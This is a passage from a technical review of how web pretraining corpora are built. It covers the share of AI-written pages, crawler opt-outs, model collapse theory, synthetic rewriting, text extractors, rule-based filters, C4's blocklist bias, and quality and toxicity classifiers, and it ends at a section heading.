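Much of the spread comes from whether an estimate covers all pages or only new ones. A snapshot contains many pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT, so the AI-written share is much higher among recent pages. According to the methods page of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only about 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset of the web. Graphite's figure is higher still, probably because it includes only articles and lists, which are cheap to mass-produce for search engines.

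Bestvater and colleagues at Pew found that 10% of English pages were machine-written, while Visokay and colleagues found 32.8%. This difference is harder to explain, since both used Open Pangram on Common Crawl. The Pew team ran the detector on the whole text of each page, including menus and notices, and did not correct for machine-written pages it missed. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text first and excluded pages with too little of it. They calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13–19% of all English pages without extraction. This closes most of the gap, but even the low end is above Pew's 10%.

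The two trends also differ, though both can be right. Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. According to Visokay and colleagues, the share of all pages has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 in the two previous years. If half of all new articles are machine-written every year, the share of all pages can keep rising as they accumulate. Graphite also did not count shop pages or company websites. But a gradual change in the detector's errors could account for some of the apparent acceleration.

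Machine-generated text probably makes up a larger share of tokens than of pages, and the token share matters more to a corpus builder. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words contain machine text, about twice the share of shorter pages. Cleaning rules like those used for C4 are unlikely to remove much of it, since chatbots write grammatical sentences with proper punctuation. He and Govindan ran such a filter, made for the pre-training corpus Dolma, before they counted sites, so their 20.9% applies only to websites with enough pages that pass it. They consider this figure a lower bound because Binoculars often misses text from the newest models.

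Corpus builders can reduce the share of machine-generated text by choosing which sites to include. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share at 29.5% on .com pages but only about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. It is 11.6% on the sites best connected to the rest of the web, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small-business sites and personal pages. But keeping only well-connected sites would also discard much of the web's human writing, because the least connected group supplies about two-fifths of the usable pages.

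### Sites that refuse crawlers

Some sites have meanwhile withdrawn from new snapshots. A website can list the pages that crawlers should not visit in a file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl's crawler follows it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) traced these files over time for the sites in C4 and two other corpora. Between April 2023 and April 2024, sites placed new restrictions on at least 5% of C4's tokens, and on at least 28% of the tokens from its most important and actively maintained sources. News publishers and forums were prominent among these sites.

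These refusals change the mix of text that remains. Suppose 24 of every 100 pages are machine-written and the owners of 10 human-written pages block the crawler. The machine-written share rises to 24 out of 90, or 27%, even though no one has published a new page. Refusals also leave the corpus with only older text from the sites that refuse. A builder who combines many snapshots may have a newspaper's articles from before it refused and none from afterwards, and Longpre and colleagues found that old text did the most harm in news.

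Opt-outs have had little effect on models so far. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers reduced performance in specialized fields such as biomedicine.

### The argument for model collapse

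Many researchers worry that models will get worse if they learn from the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this decline model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. In their argument, the first model trains on human text, and each later model trains only on data generated by the one before it.

Each dataset is a finite sample, so rare things can drop out by chance. Suppose that one page in 1,000 mentions a certain village festival, and that the first model reproduces this rate perfectly. If it writes 1,000 pages, the chance that none of them mentions the festival is

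$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

If that happens, the second model never learns about the festival and cannot pass it on. A topic that appears on one page in ten is almost certain to survive. Rare facts and unusual phrasing therefore disappear first, and each generation can lose more but cannot recover what is already gone. Real models also learn imperfectly, which adds errors.

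The same thing happens with numbers. If each generation fits a bell curve to $M$ values drawn from the previous generation's curve, using the standard maximum-likelihood method, the expected variance after $n$ generations is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{n}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 values per generation, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

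They also tested a language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuning each generation on text generated by the previous one. Perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose by 20 to 28 points when they discarded all the original text. When they kept a random tenth of it in every generation, the model deteriorated only slightly.

### What happens when old text stays

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that nobody deletes the existing web each time a new model appears. They compared replacing the old data with adding to it, in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. In their linear regression, a model predicts a number from $d$ features, using $T$ new examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$ in each generation. The expected test error of the $n$-th model is

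$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n, \qquad E_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k^2}$$

The error grows without limit when each generation's data replaces the last, but when the data accumulates, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that of the first model. After ten generations, the error is 10 times that of the first model with replacement and only 1.55 times with accumulation. Accumulation limits the error because the $k$-th batch makes up only $1/k$ of the data, so the errors in each batch have less and less influence. In small language models trained on children's stories, loss also rose when each generation's text replaced the last, but not when the researchers kept all the text.

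In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues analysed similar regression models and found that even 1% of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. This is compatible with the earlier result that error stays bounded, because a bounded error need not shrink to zero.

The web is closer to Gerstgrasser's second case, where new text is added to old text, than to the first, where new text replaces it. Old pages remain in new snapshots, and the old snapshots are still available. People also select and edit much of the machine text they publish, which neither theory includes. But a developer with a fixed training budget has to leave something out, and could replace old text by using only recent snapshots. Dolezal and colleagues add that it is still unknown whether collapse requires a model to learn from its own predecessors, or also occurs when the text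 comes from many unrelated models.

The machine-written websites in their sample were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than the other websites were, which is one sign of lost variety. They found no significant evidence that the spread of machine text had made the web less accurate or its style more uniform.

In the best test on real crawls, Penedo and colleagues (2024), who built FineWeb, trained small models on individual Common Crawl snapshots and searched the same snapshots for phrases typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". These phrases became much more common from 2023, but models trained on the later snapshots did not score worse. This is only partly reassuring, because the test ended in early 2024, when Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 7% of .com pages contained machine text. Fresher facts or leaked test questions may also have hidden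 some harm.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to test larger amounts of machine text. They mixed ordinary web text with either rewritten web pages or textbook-style passages a model had written from scratch. When rewritten pages made up a third of the data, large training runs reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. The rewritten pages caused no deterioration at the scales they studied, but the textbook-style mixtures showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The experiments covered a single generation, so they cannot show what happens when models repeatedly train on each other's output.

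### Rewriting pages on purpose

Kang's rewritten pages differ from machine text that a crawl picks up by accident, because the corpus builder chooses which pages to rewrite, knows which text is synthetic and can keep the originals. The facts also come from an existing page, so the model has less to invent. Builders usually rewrite pages to salvage those that contain something useful but would fail a quality filter.

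Su and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite web pages for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC*, where about 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic. The model rewrote low-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned high-quality pages into summaries, lists and questions with answers. In an ablation, rewriting the low-quality pages raised average accuracy by 1.5 points. Scores on a few tasks fell slightly, possibly because the rewriting had introduced false statements.

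In *Recycling the Web* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues compared models trained on good original pages alone with models trained on a mixture of those pages and rewritten ones. The mixture raised average scores on 22 tasks by 1.0 point for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.3 points at 3 billion and 2.5 points at 7 billion. It also did better than filtered text from a pool of web pages twice as large. About 82% of the rewritten text came from pages that the filter would have discarded.

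Nguyen and colleagues used a rewriting model with 70 billion parameters, which is expensive to run on billions of pages. *RePro* (2025), by Yu and Xiong, replaces it with a model of 4 billion parameters, trained with rewards for improving the text and staying faithful to the original. Adding its rewrites to the training data raised accuracy by 4.7% to 14.0% relative to training on the original text alone, and helped more than adding the larger model's rewrites.

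Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReScraper*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to extract each page's text and then keep, edit, delete or rewrite it. In its training examples, the only pages rewritten were those that had at least some educational value but would otherwise have been deleted, and RePro supplied the rewritten versions. Models trained on the resulting corpus scored 3.8% to 4.7% higher, in relative terms, than those trained on the best competing corpus. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 0.262 to 0.273, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain comes from all the operations together, so it does not measure the benefit of rewriting alone.

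Rewritten text cannot fully replace original text. Kang and colleagues found that models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text, and that the best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Synthetic corpora also start repeating the same content in different words sooner than natural ones do.

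## Extracting page text and cleaning it by rule

A program called an extractor has to turn a web page into plain text before a corpus builder can filter or rewrite it. Crawlers save pages as HTML, which uses tags to mark headings, paragraphs, links, tables and menus. Sites do not have to tag which part of a page is the article, so the extractor has to infer it. C4's engineers did not run their own extractor and instead used rules to clean the plain text that Common Crawl provides in its WET files. Most later builders run an extractor on the raw HTML and then apply rules to its output.

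### How extractors find the main text

Li, Gardner and colleagues point out in *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) that the best-known open corpora get their text from three free extractors. Nemotron-CC uses jusText, FineWeb uses Trafilatura, and DCLM uses Resiliparse.

jusText cuts a page into blocks and judges each one by its length, the share of its text inside links, and its proportion of stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). On the garden shop's page about ferns, the menu is short and consists entirely of links, so it would go. A paragraph of advice is longer, has no links and is full of stop words, so it would stay. Trafilatura has a larger set of hand-written rules and falls back on other extractors, including jusText, when it needs to. It also tries to keep lists, tables and comments, whereas jusText looks for full English sentences. Resiliparse applies simple rules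 about tags and text patterns, and its developers designed it for speed. When Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built DCLM, they found it eight times faster than Trafilatura, which matters when there are billions of pages.

To see how well extractors guess, Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, compared their output with reference texts for 2,008 recent pages of seven types. A language model drafted the reference texts, and a person reviewed the changes that later checks made. If $P$ is the share of extracted words that belong to the main text, and $R$ is the share of the main text's words that the extractor found, the score is

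$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If half of a page is boilerplate, an extractor that returns the whole page has $P = 0.5$ and $R = 1$, so it scores 0.67. The scores on the 1,497 pages that Foley set aside for development were as follows.

| Page type | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.924 | 0.871 |
| Documentation | 0.888 | 0.883 |
| Service (marketing pages) | 0.751 | 0.815 |
| Forum | 0.575 | 0.758 |
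| Product | 0.562 | 0.608 |
| Listing | 0.550 | 0.620 |
| Collection (grids of products) | 0.518 | 0.586 |

Both do well on articles, but many extractors discard anything labelled as a comment, including the posts in a forum thread. Extractors that read only the visible page also miss the product descriptions that many shops put in a block of data for search engines. Resiliparse found 74.5% of the phrases that Foley required, compared with 69.5% for Trafilatura, but it also let through 22.8% of the listed boilerplate phrases, compared with 6.6% for Trafilatura. Overall, Resiliparse scored slightly higher than Trafilatura on the development pages and slightly lower on the 511 test pages. Foley's own extractor came first on both sets.

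### Tables, code and formulas

HTML stores a table as separate cells, which an extractor has to write out as lines of text. jusText usually drops tables. Trafilatura marks the columns but sometimes loses the cells' contents, and Resiliparse separates cells with spaces but sometimes runs them together. Yu and colleagues give the example of a table row about the Cessna Citation Sovereign, a business jet, which lists its country of origin (USA), first flight (2002), number built (225), number in service (225), crew (2) and passengers (8–12). Resiliparse turned this row into "USA200222522528 - 12", and no later filter could recover the figures from that string.

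Li, Gardner and colleagues measured how the choice of extractor affects trained models. They collected Common Crawl pages with genuine data tables, extracted the text with Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version, using a mixture of 20% table pages and 80% general web text. On WikiTableQuestions, a test of answering questions about tables, the model scored 11.9% with Resiliparse's text, 3.7% with Trafilatura's and 1.6% with jusText's. A model trained on twice as much general web text, without the table pages, scored 1.1%. The model trained on Resiliparse's text still scored higher than the others when the test presented tables in Trafilatura's output format.

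Extraction can also damage program code. jusText often discards it, probably because code contains few stop words. Trafilatura keeps some code but can remove the line breaks and indentation, which are part of a Python program's meaning. Li, Gardner and colleagues added web pages containing code to the last stage of a 7-billion-parameter model's training and tested it on programming problems in five languages. The model solved 25.0% of the problems with Resiliparse's text, 24.0% with Trafilatura's, 21.4% with jusText's and 22.5% without these pages. Training on pages stripped of their code therefore seems to have been worse than training on ordinary web text. In models trained from scratch, jusText's version was again the worst, but none of the three versions did better than leaving the pages out.

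Formulas are also difficult to extract, since many sites write them in special markup or show them as images. Nemotron-CC-Math, a mathematics corpus, was built by taking the addresses of pages in existing mathematics datasets and extracting the pages' text again with the text-only browser Lynx and a language model.

### How the extractor affects the trained model

An extractor that agrees better with the reference texts does not necessarily produce better training data. Trafilatura clearly beat jusText in a 2023 comparison against reference texts, but when NVIDIA's engineers built Nemotron-CC, they found that models trained on the two extractors' output performed about equally well. Ablations, which compare models trained on each extractor's output, are therefore a better guide to choosing an extractor.

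For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens of text, either taken from Common Crawl's WET files or extracted from the raw pages with Trafilatura. With almost no other filtering, Trafilatura's text gave clearly better results. Li, Fang and colleagues ran a similar test with 1.4-billion-parameter models and cleaned every version with the rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) adds jusText to the comparison and applies only URL and language filters after extraction. The two sets of scores are on different scales.

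| Text from | DCLM test | Blu-WERP test |
|---|---|---|
| WET files | 20.7 | 40.57 |
| Resiliparse | 24.1 | 44.02 |
| Trafilatura | 24.5 | 44.29 |
| jusText | – | 44.74 |

Using any of the three extractors instead of the WET files raises the score by 3 to 4 points, and the extractors differ from one another by less than 1 point. C4 uses WET text, which is probably part of the reason it scores lower than newer corpora.

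Differences between extractors can be larger when no other cleaning follows. *FLUX* trained 530-million-parameter models on text straight from the extractors, and training on Trafilatura's text gave a score of 43.3, against 40.9 for Resiliparse's. Blu-WERP, an earlier pipeline from the same team, extracts text with jusText. Its text gave better results than DCLM's immediately after extraction, but aggressive filtering then removed most of the advantage. The team attributes this to filters that delete whole pages, which reduced the amount and variety of text. But Blu-WERP and DCLM filter their text differently, so the comparison does not isolate the extractor.

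Yu and colleagues applied the same RefinedWeb rules to the output of four extractors, one of them a trained model. They then compared language models trained on each version by core score, DCLM's average over 22 tasks. The best and worst extractors differed by 0.019 for models with 400 million parameters and by 0.003 for models with 1.4 billion. Repeated runs of a 400-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the 0.003 difference could easily be chance.

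Later filtering therefore makes the choice among good extractors less important, but it does not make up for a poor one. In the DCLM test, the WET text was filtered with the same rules as the others and still scored more than 3 points lower. Rules that keep or delete whole pages cannot remove a menu from an otherwise good page.

Extractors with similar average scores can also lead to very different sets of pages. When Li, Gardner and colleagues ran text from the three extractors through DCLM's filters and deduplication, 61% of the pages that survived did so with only one extractor. The filters work on the extracted text, so a page that passes with one extractor may be too short or too cluttered with another. Some of the difference is due to chance, because deduplication may keep a different copy of a page for each extractor.

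Pooling the surviving pages gave up to 71% more tokens than Resiliparse alone, or 58% more after another round of deduplication. A 7-billion-parameter model had a core score of 47.6 when trained on the larger pool and 47.4 when trained on Resiliparse's text alone. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 52.9 with Resiliparse's text to 50.8 with the larger pool. Loosening the quality threshold on Resiliparse's text to get a similar number of tokens lowered the MMLU score further, to 47.4. Pooling helped most when raw pages were scarce and the alternative was to repeat the same text more often.

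### What the rules measure

After extracting the text, corpus builders run each page through fixed tests. Many of these tests come from C4 or MassiveText, the corpus DeepMind assembled for its Gopher model.

Length rules remove error messages and empty pages. A common setting drops any page of 50 words or fewer, which also removes short definitions and answers. Punctuation rules separate sentences from menus, headings and lists of keywords. C4's version deletes individual lines, whereas most later versions keep or delete the whole page based on the share of its lines that end in punctuation.

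Other rules measure repetition within a page, for example as the share of its characters in repeated lines. Suppose a shop lists 40 products, each with a name of 30 characters followed by the 13-character line "Add to basket". The repeated lines contain 40 × 13 = 520 of the page's 1,720 characters, or 30%. MassiveText's limit is 20%, so its filter would remove the page.

Symbol rules compare the number of symbols, such as hash signs, with the number of words, or measure the share of characters that are letters. They catch garbled text and pages of cut-off previews, but also mathematical writing.

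### C4's rules tested one by one

After applying MassiveText's rules and removing duplicates, Penedo and colleagues noticed that models trained on C4, a much older and smaller corpus, still did better on some tests. The gap was clearest on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They therefore applied each of C4's rules separately to the April 2019 snapshot, which was also C4's source, and trained a model on each result.

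| Rule | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | about 30% | largest gain from any single rule |
| Word lengths | 4.3% | small gain |
| Curly bracket | 2.8% | small gain |
| "Lorem ipsum", "Javascript", policy phrases | under 0.5% each | too few removals to test singly |
| All of these except final punctuation | about 7% | larger gain than final punctuation alone |

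With all the rules applied, the new text matched C4 on the one benchmark used. The researchers still dropped the final-punctuation rule, because the other rules together improved the score more than it did and removed less than a quarter as much text. The benchmark consists of ordinary prose, so the result cannot show how the curly-bracket rule affects a model's ability to program.

### How FineWeb's own rules came about

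Earlier builders mostly wrote rules after reading samples of pages. Penedo and colleagues instead compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot. The worse version came from removing duplicates across all snapshots at once, which left many adverts, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted pages. They computed more than 50 statistics for both versions and looked for values that were more common in the worse one. For example, it had many more pages in which fewer than 12% of the lines ended in punctuation, so 12% became a candidate threshold.

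This produced 16 candidate rules. The team trained models on text filtered by each candidate and chose three. If a page fails any of the three, the whole page is removed.

| Measure | Page removed if | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lines ending in punctuation | 0.12 or less | 10.14% |
| Share of characters in repeated lines | 0.1 or more | 12.47% |
| Share of lines under 30 characters | 0.67 or more | 3.73% |

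The paper's appendix gives 0.01 for the second threshold and 3.37% for the last figure, so the published values contain at least two errors. Together the rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. They did better than C4's punctuation rule, which removed 30% of tokens.

The fern page shows why the new punctuation rule is gentler than C4's. Suppose an extractor has removed the menu, the notices and the shop's address. Of the remaining seven lines, four end in punctuation, three are under 30 characters, and none repeats. The page passes all three tests and keeps its title and list of materials, which C4's rule deleted.

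The evidence for each separate rule is weak. The 16 candidates scored between 42.03 and 42.93, and some of that spread must be noise. Deleting pages with an average line length under 56 characters gave 42.12, one of the lowest scores, while a version that removed half as many tokens gave the highest. The evidence for combining the rules is stronger, because the combined gain also appeared when the team trained on 350 billion tokens.

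Yu and colleagues later compared the complete rule sets of C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb on one pool of 18 million pages. FineWeb's rules gave the best core score for a 400-million-parameter model (0.147, against 0.133 for unfiltered text), but RefinedWeb's were best at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The rankings partly reflect how much text each rule set left. C4's rules left so little that the text had to be repeated about 11 times to fill the largest model's training budget, and that model scored 0.241, against 0.280 with unfiltered text.

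The researchers also used a language model to assess 5,000 pages. Depending on the rule, it rated 31–65% of the pages the rule had dropped as worth keeping. One remedy is to delete bad lines instead of whole pages, which the *FLUX* team tested with 530-million-parameter models. A standard set of page filters, including C4's blocklist, left 23.4 billion tokens and gave a score of 44.24. A version that dropped the blocklist and removed more kinds of unwanted text line by line left 27.2 billion tokens and gave a score of 45.45. The team changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to dropping the blocklist alone.

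### What C4's blocklist removed

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that C4's blocklist had deleted and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others contained pages about science, medicine, health, law and politics.

They then tested whether pages that mention certain groups were more likely to disappear. For each of 22 sets of identity terms, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between a mention and removal:

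$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{mention and removal})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{removal})}$$

This is zero if the blocklist removes pages with the term as often as other pages, and positive if it removes them more often. If it removed 8% of all pages but 40% of those with the term, the fraction would be 5. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above those for racial and ethnic groups.

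Some of these pages were pornographic, so the researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither sexual nor offensive. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. With samples this small, the true shares could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

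The blocklist also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages are in White-aligned English and 0.07% are in African American English.

These labels come from a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets, which learned to associate words with US census data on the ethnic make-up of the places where people posted them. Web pages are usually longer and more formal than tweets. The labels also describe a page's language rather than its author, so an article in standard English by a Black journalist would probably be labelled White-aligned.

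The small number of pages in African American English is another reason to be cautious about the 42% removal rate. C4 contains about 255,000 of them, so that rate means the blocklist deleted about 185,000 more, only 0.6% of the 30 million pages it removed. If the model misclassified the slang on even a small share of pornographic pages as African American English, the true removal rate would be much lower than 42%. The findings about sexual orientation do not have this weakness, because they come from word searches and from reading the pages.

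Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists. They argue that models trained on a corpus filtered this way will work less well for the people whose text is missing. They also point out that a page can be hateful without using any listed word, and that some slurs are much less offensive when members of the group they target use them about themselves.

There is still a good case for removing some of this text. If the sample is representative, about 9 million of the removed pages belong to largely sexual clusters. Most of the sampled pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were sexual or offensive, so restoring all such pages would strengthen the association between these words and pornography. FineWeb has a milder form of this problem, with religious terms linked to dating in phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles".

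FineWeb's builders and the FLUX team removed adult websites by URL instead of searching pages for blocked words. This keeps medical articles that use such words but misses offensive text on ordinary sites, and Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of toxic pages remain. Some builders therefore use classifiers that score the whole text.

### Mathematics and code under uniform rules

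Rules tuned on ordinary prose treat mathematics and code as damaged text. Yu and colleagues compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text, using three rule sets and three model sizes. In eight of the nine comparisons, the model trained on filtered text scored lower on symbolic problem solving, a group of five tasks. With FineWeb's rules, for example, the smallest model's score fell from 0.156 to 0.111. Repeated training text is unlikely to explain this drop, since that model saw the filtered text less than twice. FineWeb's documentation says the corpus probably contains little code and recommends adding some from elsewhere.

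Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese technology company Meituan, responded in *CuraWeb* by checking a standard set of rules against sampled pages. They dropped five rules, including one that removed pages consisting mostly of bullet points, and relaxed three others. One of the relaxed rules had removed any page in which letters made up less than 80% of the characters, and they lowered that threshold to 26%. In the line `f(x) = 3x^2 + 2x - 5`, 4 of the 14 characters other than spaces are letters, or 29%, so a page of such lines fails the old rule but narrowly passes the new one. Pages that a classifier identifies as mathematics, science or code skip all the rules.

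With these changes, 87.3% of 39.1 billion pages passed the rules, compared with 32.6% under the old settings. Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that the old rules discarded too much useful text, but the extra pages could be low-quality. Their next filter, a model that scores each page's writing, coherence, completeness and safety, removed about a third of the pages that had passed. They did not train a model to test the new rules separately from the rest of their pipeline.

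ReScraper, Yu and colleagues' small model, replaces both the extractor and the rules. It reads all the visible text of a page as numbered lines and lists the ones to remove, so it can keep a table or a list that Resiliparse would damage. On one news page, ReScraper found the article, while Resiliparse returned a sidebar of trending headlines. When the researchers switched off ReScraper's extraction step, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's core score fell from 0.273 to 0.228. But cleaning 18 million pages took 494 hours of GPU time, about twice as long as training that model, and the August 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl has more than 100 times as many pages.

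## Classifiers that select for quality or against toxicity

Fixed rules can filter out broken pages, but they cannot separate a clear explanation from a sales pitch with the same punctuation. A large language model can, but it costs too much to run on billions of pages. Most builders of recent corpora therefore use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text they have chosen as good. Some also use a toxicity classifier, which scores pages for insults, threats and obscenity and can replace a blocklist.

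### How to build a quality classifier

The corpus builder first collects positive examples, such as Wikipedia articles, and negative examples, usually random pages from the crawl. The builder then trains a small model to tell the two groups apart, uses it to score every page, and discards pages that score below a chosen threshold.

The classifier can be very simple. When Li, Fang and colleagues built DCLM, they compared seven ways of selecting pages. The best was fastText, which classifies a page mainly by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the pages it selected had a core score (DCLM's 22-task average, here out of 100) of 30.2, compared with 27.5 without selection. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6. Keeping the pages with the best links from other pages gave 26.1, worse than no selection.

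The choice of positive examples matters at least as much. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the top 10% of pages ranked by fastText scored 35.7 when the classifier's positive examples came from Wikipedia and 41.0 when they were answers to questions and instructions. Li, Fang and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality did little to help find good training text. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a small language model, therefore chooses positive examples partly by whether they improve a model trained on them.

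### The main designs

OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 scored crawled pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three points from other users. OpenAI then sampled pages at random, favoring those with higher scores, so some low-scoring pages got in. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes this kind of sampling as a precaution against the classifier's biases. Li, Fang and colleagues used positive examples similar to OpenAI's but kept only the top 10% of pages. Their model scored 37.5, barely more than the 36.9 of a model trained on RefinedWeb, which relies on rules and deduplication alone.

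The CCNet pipeline uses no negative examples. It trains a simple language model on Wikipedia, measures each page's perplexity under that model, and keeps the pages with low perplexity. This favours text worded like an encyclopaedia, so the filter may discard sound advice written in slang. Li, Fang and colleagues tested a similar filter, using a small model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and the core score rose from 27.5 to 29.0. CC-100, a corpus made with CCNet, later performed poorly compared with the Pile.

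The positive examples for DCLM's classifier come from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions with answers, and from popular posts in Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%. Rules and deduplication remove text before the classifier runs, so the finished corpus has only 1.6% of the original tokens (3.8 trillion of 240 trillion).

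For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 GPU hours. They kept pages that scored at least 3. The threshold can greatly affect a corpus's size. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), raising a similar threshold from 3 to 4 reduced the corpus from 15.2 billion to 2.7 billion tokens.

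In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) combined DCLM's classifier with two of their own, each trained on educational ratings from a different language model. Each classifier sorted the pages into 20 equal groups, and each page's final group was the highest it received from any of the three. The researchers then continued training a partly trained model on text from each group, compared the results on nine tasks, and used the comparison to merge the 20 groups into five tiers.

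| Tier | Groups | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 12.6% |
| Medium-high | 18 | 11.5% |
| Medium | 12–17 | 46.2% |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 20.4% |
| Low | 0–6 | 9.2% |

The top tier would contain 5% of pages if all three classifiers gave their highest scores to the same pages, and 14% (1 − 0.95³) if their scores were unrelated. It actually contains 12.6% of tokens, which suggests that the classifiers often give their highest scores to different pages, although longer pages in that tier could explain part of the figure.

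The published gains come from different tests and model sizes, so they do not rank the designs.

| Design | Share kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's positive examples, as imitated for DCLM | 10% of pages | core score 37.5, against 36.9 for RefinedWeb |
| Perplexity, similar to CCNet | depends on the cut-off | core score from 27.5 to 29.0 |
| DCLM | 10% of pages | core score from 27.5 to 30.2 |
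| FineWeb-Edu | 9% of tokens | MMLU from 33% to 37%, ARC from 46% to 57% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 13% of tokens | MMLU 59.0%, against 53.4% for DCLM |

ARC consists of school science questions. Nemotron-CC's high-quality part also includes half a trillion tokens of machine-written questions and answers, so its gain is not due to the classifiers alone. *DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took all the general web text for its 3-billion-parameter model from Nemotron-CC.

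### Quality and toxicity filters on C4

Longpre and colleagues tested both kinds of classifier on a version of C4 without the blocklist. Their quality classifier, which Google had used for its GLaM and PaLM models, scores pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their toxicity classifier was Perspective, a Google service trained on comments from online forums. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version and fine-tuned it to answer questions. They also tried inverse filters, which remove the pages rated highest in quality or lowest in toxicity.

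| Filter | Text kept | All questions | Books | Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 91% | +2.5 | −2.2 | +6.4 |
| Quality | 84% | +1.0 | −4.0 | −0.3 |
| Quality | 73% | +1.2 | −3.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | 46% | +0.7 | −6.7 | +0.8 |
| Quality, inverse | 73% | −3.1 | +2.1 | −2.7 |
| Toxicity | 98% | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Toxicity | 86% | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Toxicity | 61% | −2.7 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
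| Toxicity, inverse | 92% | +1.7 | +3.8 | +4.9 |

The figures are changes in points from the model trained on all the text. Dropping the worst 9% of pages helped most, and even the model trained on less than half the text did slightly better than the unfiltered one. But performance on questions about books fell at every threshold, and rose when the researchers removed the best pages instead. Longpre and colleagues could not predict these effects from the characteristics of the text. Books score high on this classifier, but filtering with it did not improve performance on questions about books. Academic and biomedical writing scores low, yet performance on questions in those fields improved the most. The researchers trained only one model for each setting, so the small differences between the three stricter quality filters could be due to chance.

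Toxicity filtering lowered the average at every threshold except the mildest. Longpre and colleagues note that losing training text could be the cause. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the strictest quality filter removed more text and still slightly improved the model.

The model trained with the strictest toxicity filter generated the least toxic text but was also the worst at recognising toxicity, which content moderation requires. The model trained with the inverse toxicity filter did best on every recognition test. The researchers measured toxic output with Perspective, the same classifier that had selected the training text. They may therefore have overestimated the benefit of filtering, since a model could still have learned kinds of abuse that Perspective misses.

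Quality filtering improved the models' recognition of toxicity by about 2% but made them write more toxic text. One reason may be that quality and toxicity often go together. In C4, pages with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than other pages. In the Pile, books had the most profane and sexual content as well as some of the best writing. This cannot be the full explanation, because the inverse quality filter increased toxic output too.

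### What a quality score measures

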